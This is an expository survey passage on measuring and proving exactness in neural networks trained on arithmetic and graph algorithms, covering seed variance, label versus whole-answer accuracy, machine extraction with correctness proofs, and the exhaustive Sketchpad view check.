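*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports a similar decay that also varied strongly with the seed. The task was to find shortest routes on a map of 250 towns by naming, for each town, the one before it on the route from a starting point. The farthest town was 63 roads away, compared with at most 15 in training. One version of the network passes real numbers from step to step. With three different seeds, its accuracy peaked at 54%, 62% and 89% of the towns, then fell to 23%, 11% and 55% after 71 steps.

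A second version passes along only yes-or-no values, and it named all 250 towns correctly with each of three seeds. It had less to learn, though, because it adds up route lengths by a fixed rule that Mohsenvand built in. In another task, the network had to decide whether a set of conditions on 500 yes-or-no variables, each involving two variables, could all hold at once. It made no errors with two of three seeds and one error with the third. That third run fails the standard of exactness, even though its accuracy would round to 100%.

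### A multiplier that passed up to 4,096 bits

Testing every pair of numbers soon becomes impossible as the numbers get longer. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton to multiply binary numbers of 2 to 6 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

The grid starts with the products of each bit of one number with each bit of the other. At each step, these products move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries to the next row. This is long multiplication in small steps, and each cell's update depends only on its immediate neighbours. The network learns the rule for a single step from grids at random stages of a calculation. After each step, the program rounds every cell to a whole number.

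Wei trained four sizes of the network from ten seeds each:

| Weights | Successful seeds | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 3 of 10 | 5 with misaligned carries, 2 with gradual decay |
| 161 | 9 of 10 | 1 with misaligned carries |
| 321 | 10 of 10 | none |
| 641 | 10 of 10 | none |

Increasing the network from 81 to 161 weights raised the number of successes from 3 to 9 in ten runs. This was a real difference, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The increase from 9 to 10 successes could easily be luck. Wei concludes that networks with 161 weights or more learn the rule reliably, which is a little strong because one of the ten runs with 161 weights failed.

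Wei tested the network on 200 random pairs for each length up to 16 bits, and on 50 for each longer length. The network with 321 weights got all of them right. Fifty correct answers alone are consistent with an error rate of almost 6%.

The design makes the evidence stronger than that. Multiplying two 4,096-bit numbers takes 4,106 steps on a grid of 8,192 by 4,096 cells, so the network applies its rule about 140 billion times. Many of these updates involve only empty cells, but a mistake on any common pattern of neighbours would very probably make the product wrong. The rounding also stops small errors from building up, as they can in a Neural GPU, which uses real numbers. The network could still fail on a pattern that random numbers rarely produce. Wei could have reduced this risk with little computation by testing all 4,096 pairs of 6-bit numbers.

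For comparison, Wei also trained five other networks on the same grids: three Transformers with different ways of marking positions, a small network that processes each cell separately, and Mamba, which reads the grid as a single long sequence. According to Wei, all five predicted single steps with 100% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to apply the step repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training.

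This cannot be quite right for the last network, which receives no information about neighbouring cells and so cannot predict what will move into a cell. The single-step test may also have been easier than it sounds. Wei stopped each training calculation after a random number of steps, up to four times the number of bits in the numbers being multiplied, but a product is usually finished after about as many steps as there are bits. The right prediction for most training grids was therefore that nothing changes.

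For the other four, there are two plausible reasons why a perfect single-step score did not carry over. First, a rare error is more likely to occur over many steps. A network that gets a whole step right 99.9% of the time completes the 1,032 steps of a 1,024-bit product without a mistake in only 36% of cases. Second, the grids get larger, which Wei blames for the failure of the Transformers, whose attention weights depend on the number of cells. Measuring single-step accuracy on larger grids would show how much each reason contributes.

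### Label accuracy and wholly correct answers

Some tasks require many separate labels per input, and researchers often report the share of labels that are correct. Hara and Watanabe (2026) show in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* that this share can be a poor measure of how often all of an input's labels are correct.

One of the tasks uses directed graphs, which are sets of objects joined by one-way links. For every ordered pair of objects, the network must decide whether one can get from the first to the second in at most six links. A graph of 10 objects has 90 such pairs and a graph of 500 has 249,500. Over ten seeds, the networks got 97.56% of the labels right.

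To find out how many graphs were wholly correct, we need to know where the errors were. Take a group of m graphs with L labels each and e wrong labels in total. If the errors are spread as widely as possible, every error spoils a different graph. If they are packed together, they fill up one graph after another. The number of wholly correct graphs is therefore

at least max(0, m − e) and at most m − e/L, with e/L rounded up

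100 graphs of 10 objects have 9,000 labels. If 100 labels are wrong, the label accuracy is 98.9%, but the number of graphs with every label correct could be anything from 0 to 98.

Hara and Watanabe saved only the total number of errors for each seed and graph size. From these totals, they could tell only that between 1,359 and 5,622 of the 6,280 test graphs were wholly correct, or 22% to 90%. An error count for each graph would have given the exact number, but getting those counts now would require running the networks again.

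A second weakness of the average is that large graphs dominate it. One graph of 500 objects contributes as many labels as 2,772 graphs of 10. The networks got 81% of the labels right on graphs of 10 objects and 100% on graphs of 500. But in the graphs of 500, every object could reach every other within six links, so a network that always output yes would also have scored 100%.

Only two of the ten runs made no errors on the test graphs. Hara and Watanabe also extracted a logical formula from each trained network and compared it with the correct rule. The same two runs passed, and each of the other eight had a counterexample. The median label accuracy of the ten runs was 98.7%, so that figure alone would not have shown that most of them had learned a wrong rule.

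A network can make no errors in validation or testing and still have learned a wrong rule. This happened in at least two of the 108 error-free runs across Hara and Watanabe's 14 tasks. One network had to recognise objects with exactly one outgoing link, and the other had to recognise objects with exactly two. Both had added a condition that at least one object in the graph must not be red, which makes no difference unless every object is red. If each object were red with probability one half, that would happen in about one in 1,000 graphs of 10 objects and one in a million graphs of 20. Hara and Watanabe found the mistake by reading the formulas and confirmed it by building all-red graphs.

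## Proving that a trained network is exact on every input

Hara and Watanabe found the mistake about all-red graphs because they had a formula to read. People can check a formula or a short list of rules by algebra or induction. It is harder to turn a trained network, whose weights are all slightly off, into such a formula or list.

### Rounding the weights and checking the formula

Arithmetic units make this fairly easy. Take a network with an NAU and an NMU that has passed the multiplication test.

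1. Round each of the 202 weights to the nearest value its unit is meant to use: −1, 0 or 1 in the NAU, and 0 or 1 in the NMU.
2. Write out the formula that the rounded weights give.
3. Check that the first layer adds up exactly the two intended slices and that the second layer multiplies the two sums.

If the formula is a × b, the rounded network is correct for every input, apart from the computer's own rounding errors. The proof doesn't cover the original network, whose slightly inexact weights can cause large errors on very large inputs. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore needs to use the rounded network.

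Rounding can also turn an exact network into a wrong one. Suppose two adding NACs have learned a − b. Both outputs of the first layer are 0.625(a − b), and both weights in the second layer are 0.8. The result is exact, because

2 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 1

but all the weights that are not zero round to 1 or −1, and the rounded network returns 2(a − b). With purely linear layers, we can avoid this by multiplying the weights along each path first and rounding only the totals. There is no such shortcut for an ordinary ReLU network, whose weights have no particular values to round to.

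The other problem is that a network may fit the data without having settled on a discrete solution. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* shows how common this can be. Its formula trees mix several possible inputs at each node during training, and rounding then keeps only the input with the largest weight. Out of 5,376 runs, 77% had a training loss below 0.01 before rounding, but only 32% had an MSE below 0.01 afterwards. Every run in that 32% also met far stricter limits, including an MSE below 10⁻²⁰ on the training points. A small error was therefore weak evidence that a run had found the formula unless it was measured after rounding, when it was nearly conclusive.

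The study counts a run as a recovery if it meets these numerical limits, without proving that the network is exact. But each surviving run yields an explicit formula, so a proof would take only some algebra.

### Learning an algorithm from an expert's actions

Numbers of any length need a different approach, because a fixed formula can only cover a limited number of digits. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion train a small network to do written arithmetic on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops.

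The network learns from a hand-written program, called the expert, which adds and multiplies using the methods taught in school. The training data record what the expert reads, writes and does next, but not its internal state, such as whether it is carrying a 1, so the network has to learn what to remember.

Its memory is a list of numbers h. For each symbol x there are three tables of weights, A, B and C:

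- new memory = A[x] · h
- scores for the symbol to write = B[x] · h
- scores for the move = C[x] · h

The network takes the symbol and the move with the highest scores.

Uniform length generalization is the number of digits at which the network makes no mistakes on ten random pairs of numbers. Robust length generalization also requires the network to be correct on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777 + 444. There are 4 such pairs in binary and 100 in decimal. The Neural GPU's failures on long carries and symmetric numbers are the reason for including these pairs.

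A network passes only if every action matches the expert's. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes 50,070,010 actions. The procedure tests the maximum length first and, if the network passes, stops without testing shorter lengths.

| Task | Training examples | Longest numbers in training | Maximum test length | Runs that reached it on both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
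| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Tests on repeated digits revealed failures that tests on random digits did not. All nine runs for binary addition reached 5,000 digits on random pairs, but four failed at that length on repeated digits. In a separate experiment, another type of network (a GRU) could add random 5,000-digit numbers halfway through training, but at that point it could handle repeated digits only up to a length of 526.

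These tests still can't settle whether a network is exact. The researchers constructed a wrong binary adder that behaves exactly like the expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. They also proved that no program can calculate, for every pair of such machines, a length up to which testing would be enough. Papazov and colleagues had relied on random tests for a similar reason in their 2025 workshop paper. Proofs for particular machines are still possible, and the newer paper gives eight.

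### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

The proofs require something simpler than the network, so the researchers extract a finite-state machine from it. This machine has a finite number of internal states and a fixed rule for what to do when it reads a given symbol in a given state.

1. Run the trained network on a sample of inputs and record its memory h after every step.
2. Group memories that lie within a small distance of each other, directly or through a chain of neighbours. Each group becomes a state.
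3. If the same state and symbol lead to several groups, merge those groups.
4. If a merged state would require two different actions for the same symbol, halve the distance and start again.
5. Combine states that behave identically.

For binary addition, this gives a machine with 22 states, while the expert has 11. The two can still carry out the same algorithm, because one machine may use several states where another uses one.

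A second method uses a version of the network whose memory and weights are probabilities. Further training with a penalty pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, and the most likely option becomes the machine's rule. This version could not learn even small training sets for decimal arithmetic, so it was used only for the binary tasks and a universal machine, which reads the description of another program and runs it.

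The proof that an extracted adder matches the expert divides the expert's work into phases, such as looking for the plus sign or passing on a carry. Binary addition has 27 phases. For each phase, the proof lists the states the extracted machine can be in and checks every symbol that can occur there. In every case, both machines must write the same symbol, make the same move, and continue to a matching phase. Binary addition takes 50 such checks, and decimal multiplication takes 1,509.

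The checks cover numbers of every length only if the list of phases is complete. The proof of this follows the expert's running total. If A is the first number and b₀, b₁ and so on are the binary digits of the second, starting from the right, the total after k digits is

A + b₀ + 2b₁ + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹bₖ₋₁

Processing one more digit keeps this pattern, so by induction it holds after every digit, and the total after the last digit is the correct sum.

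Five of the eight proofs concern machines from the grouping method, one for each arithmetic task and one for the universal machine. The other three concern machines from the probability method. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs. The researchers verified them, and a program repeats the finite checks.

Proofs about trained networks date back to 2017. According to *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Cai, Shin and Song proved that a network had learned addition and several sorting methods for all inputs. But their training data showed the network which subprogram to call and when to return from it.

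### From the extracted machine to the network

The eight proofs apply to the extracted machines. To extend them to the trained networks, the researchers need an assumption for each extraction method.

For the grouping method, they assume that no further run of the network would change the extracted machine. They tested this by adding inputs one at a time. For binary addition, the machine stopped changing at the fourth of 100 inputs, which is good evidence for the assumption. For decimal multiplication, it kept changing until input 1,870 of 2,000, so another few thousand inputs might well change it again.

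For the probability method, they assume that the network's memory always stays close to a single state. Let ε be the largest distance from that state, ρ the largest rounding error in a score, and μ the smallest lead of the correct action over any other when the memory is exactly in one state. The network then always takes the same action as the machine if

μ > ε + 2ρ

because an imprecise memory can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding can reduce it by at most 2ρ.

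The condition has to hold for calculations of any length. After the extra training, every rule of the binary adder had a probability above 1 − 0.00000012. A leak of 0.00000012 hardly matters in one step, but if it happened at every step and nothing flowed back, over 99% of the probability would be in the wrong states after 50 million steps. Longer training with a stronger penalty made the leaks far smaller, but never exactly zero.

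As with rounded weights, the practical solution is to run the extracted machine instead of the network. The machine is small, and its correctness doesn't depend on any assumption about the network's memory.

### Checking every possible step

The proof in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applies to the network itself, which is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that processes images and text, with about 1% extra weights trained for arithmetic. An ordinary program, called the runtime, lays out a problem on a sheet of cells and shows the network three cells at a time. The network returns a digit and, depending on the operation, a carry and the next operation. The runtime writes these down and moves on. The network keeps no memory between steps.

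This makes the number of different steps finite. In column addition, the three cells hold a carry (blank or 1) and two digits (each blank or 0 to 9), so there are

2 × 11 × 11 = 242

possible views. Multiplication has 1,553 views, and subtraction and division add 651, for a total of 2,446. The same views also suffice for square roots and greatest common divisors.

Correctness on the 2,446 views extends to all numbers by induction. If the sheet is correct before a step, the view is one of the 2,446 and the network gives the right output for it, so the sheet is also correct after the step. A calculation of any length is therefore correct if the network is right on every view. Conversely, if the network is wrong on a view that some problem reaches, it makes an error on that problem.

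Random problems are a poor substitute for this check. Nine sums of between 4 and 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 addition views. In another test by Mohsenvand, the network solved all 220 long sums and products, while GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217. On its own, a perfect score on 220 problems is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.4%.

All 2,446 views passed in three and a half minutes on the laptop that runs the model. For each view, Mohsenvand recorded the margin, which is how far the correct output's score exceeds the next highest. The smallest margin was 3.02, so the outputs stay correct as long as every score shifts by less than 1.51.

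The margins matter because the same weights can give different scores on different hardware or in a different number format. Storing the weights of an earlier version with 4 bits each turned some margins from +9.4 into −8.9. Processing several views together also changes the scores, by up to 1.09 in the combinations that Mohsenvand tried. This is within the limit, but he tested only a random sample of combinations.

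### Why the network must not read its earlier steps

Language models usually solve long problems by writing out their steps and rereading them as they go. Mohsenvand proves that, in general, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model that works this way is exact.

The proof constructs a model that passes any given set of tests and still fails later. In one version, the model should repeat the same answer at every step, and its correct answer leads by a margin R. One part of the model also adds a little to the score of a wrong answer. At step i, it adds

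4R(i + 2) / (E + 2i + 6)

where E is a constant that we can choose freely. The addition exceeds R as soon as 2i is greater than E − 2. With E = 1,003, the model is right for the first 500 steps and wrong from step 501. A larger E moves the first mistake beyond any test.

A model that reads its own steps may still be exact on every input. The guarantee holds again if one can prove that the earlier steps never shift a score by more than half the smallest margin. This has to be shown for texts of every length, which testing can't do.

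### What the Sketchpad proof leaves to ordinary software

The induction assumes that the runtime shows only views from the list and that its methods are correct. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs about the network, but Mohsenvand has not proved these two assumptions in Lean. The methods are standard ones, such as long division, and the runtime checks at each step that the view is on the list. A mistake in the runtime's code could still give wrong answers.

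The guarantee also holds only for the device that ran the check. On a new graphics processor, the software rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest margins unless the user asks for a full check. This partial check is a sensible way to look for errors, but it does not prove that the network is exact on the new device.

The network trained on all 2,446 views, so the check shows that it has memorised a table correctly. In multiplication, the network's outputs determine the order of operations, but in division and square roots the runtime controls the outer loop. The controllers in *Differentiable Exact Learning* had to learn more, since they control every move and trained on only a few short problems.

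### Guarantees about training itself

All these proofs start from an already trained network. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) instead proves that a particular way of training leads to exact results with high probability.

One approach breaks binary addition into small rules, such as how to combine two digits in one column. Each rule becomes one training example, and the examples share no features, so learning one interferes as little as possible with the others. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes only 40 examples, although there are about a million possible pairs. To add two numbers, the network applies all the relevant rules at once, its outputs are converted to 0 or 1, and the result is fed back in as the next input.

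The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit where that layer becomes infinitely wide. In this limit, an earlier theorem gives the result of training: over random starting weights, each output follows a bell curve with a known mean and variance. If a bit should be 1, its mean is

w₁ + u · w₀

Here w₁ is positive and comes from the rule that applies, w₀ is zero or negative, and u counts the training examples that set the same bit but do not apply. The mean is positive if u is less than −w₁/w₀. If the bit should be 0, no applicable rule sets it, so the mean is zero or negative.

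The main assumption is that u always stays below this limit. Back de Luca and colleagues show that this holds for addition, multiplication, rearranging bits, and a single instruction that is enough to build any computer program. For addition, the limit is 4 and u is at most 1.

A correct mean does not make an individual network correct. Its output varies with its starting weights and can easily end up on the wrong side of zero. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore train N networks independently and average their outputs before rounding. For one step on a given input, the average gives every bit correctly with probability at least 1 − δ if

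N ≥ 8 · (σ²/μ²) · ln(2k/δ)

where σ² is the variance, μ is the mean, k is the number of training examples, and σ²/μ² takes its largest value over all inputs and bits.

Suppose this largest value is 10. For 10-bit addition and δ = 1%, the formula gives an N of about 720 networks. To cover all million inputs and up to 20 steps for each, we multiply the number inside the logarithm by both figures, which raises N to only about 2,070. N grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so 20-bit addition would take about four times as many networks.

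The guarantee requires a rather artificial kind of training, in which the data must contain every rule separately and longer numbers require new networks. Real networks also have a finite width. Back de Luca and colleagues trained networks with 50,000 hidden units, but only to rearrange bits. For addition and multiplication, they checked the theoretical mean on random examples without training such networks.

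### Proofs and success rates

The theorem about training gives a lower bound on the success rate. With δ = 1%, at least 99% of such groups of networks would be exact, and no one has to train 100 groups to establish this. Each of the other proofs covers a single trained network or a machine extracted from it, and would be just as valid if that network were the only success in a thousand runs.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* uses only one seed for each training schedule, so its runs don't show how common success is. Because its main networks always start from the same weights, a new seed would change only the training examples and their order. Three other data seeds also led to long correct calculations, but three are too few to estimate a success rate.

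We could get both kinds of information by training from many seeds and counting how many networks we can prove exact. This seems feasible for binary addition. Its two proofs share the same 27 phases and the same argument about the expert, so a program could probably repeat the 50 or so remaining checks for each new machine. For Sketchpad, one check takes minutes. Training there continues until every view passes, so we would measure the share of seeds that reach that point within a fixed number of steps.

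Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, measured how many trained networks could be proved to reach a high accuracy. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible pairs. From an explanation of how the networks work, they derived a method that proves a minimum accuracy in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. With this method, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate.

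That figure depends on the explanation as well as on the networks, because a network that works differently from the explanation can be correct on every pair and still get no useful guarantee. An accuracy of 95% also allows 720 wrong pairs, so it does not show that a network is exact. There are few enough inputs that Wu and colleagues could count the exact networks by trying every pair, but their aim was to test the explanation.

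Hara and Watanabe checked the formulas for reachability in graphs and found that two out of ten networks were exact. This came closer to measuring a rate of exact networks, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

In Madsen and Johansen's multiplication test, the network with an NAU and an NMU passed in 98 of 100 runs, with a mean sparsity error of 0.0000004. Even if one successful run accounted for all of that error, its worst weight would be only 98 × 0.0000004, or about 0.00004, from a whole number. So in all 98 successful runs, every weight is practically a whole number.

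The weights must also be the right whole numbers. If a single first-layer weight were 1 instead of 0, it would add an input of about 4 to one of the sums, and the product would be off by about 400. The squared error would then be 160,000, a million times the threshold. All 98 networks should therefore become exact when their weights are rounded. The two failed runs might too, if their weights were approaching the right values when training stopped, but the published averages exclude them.
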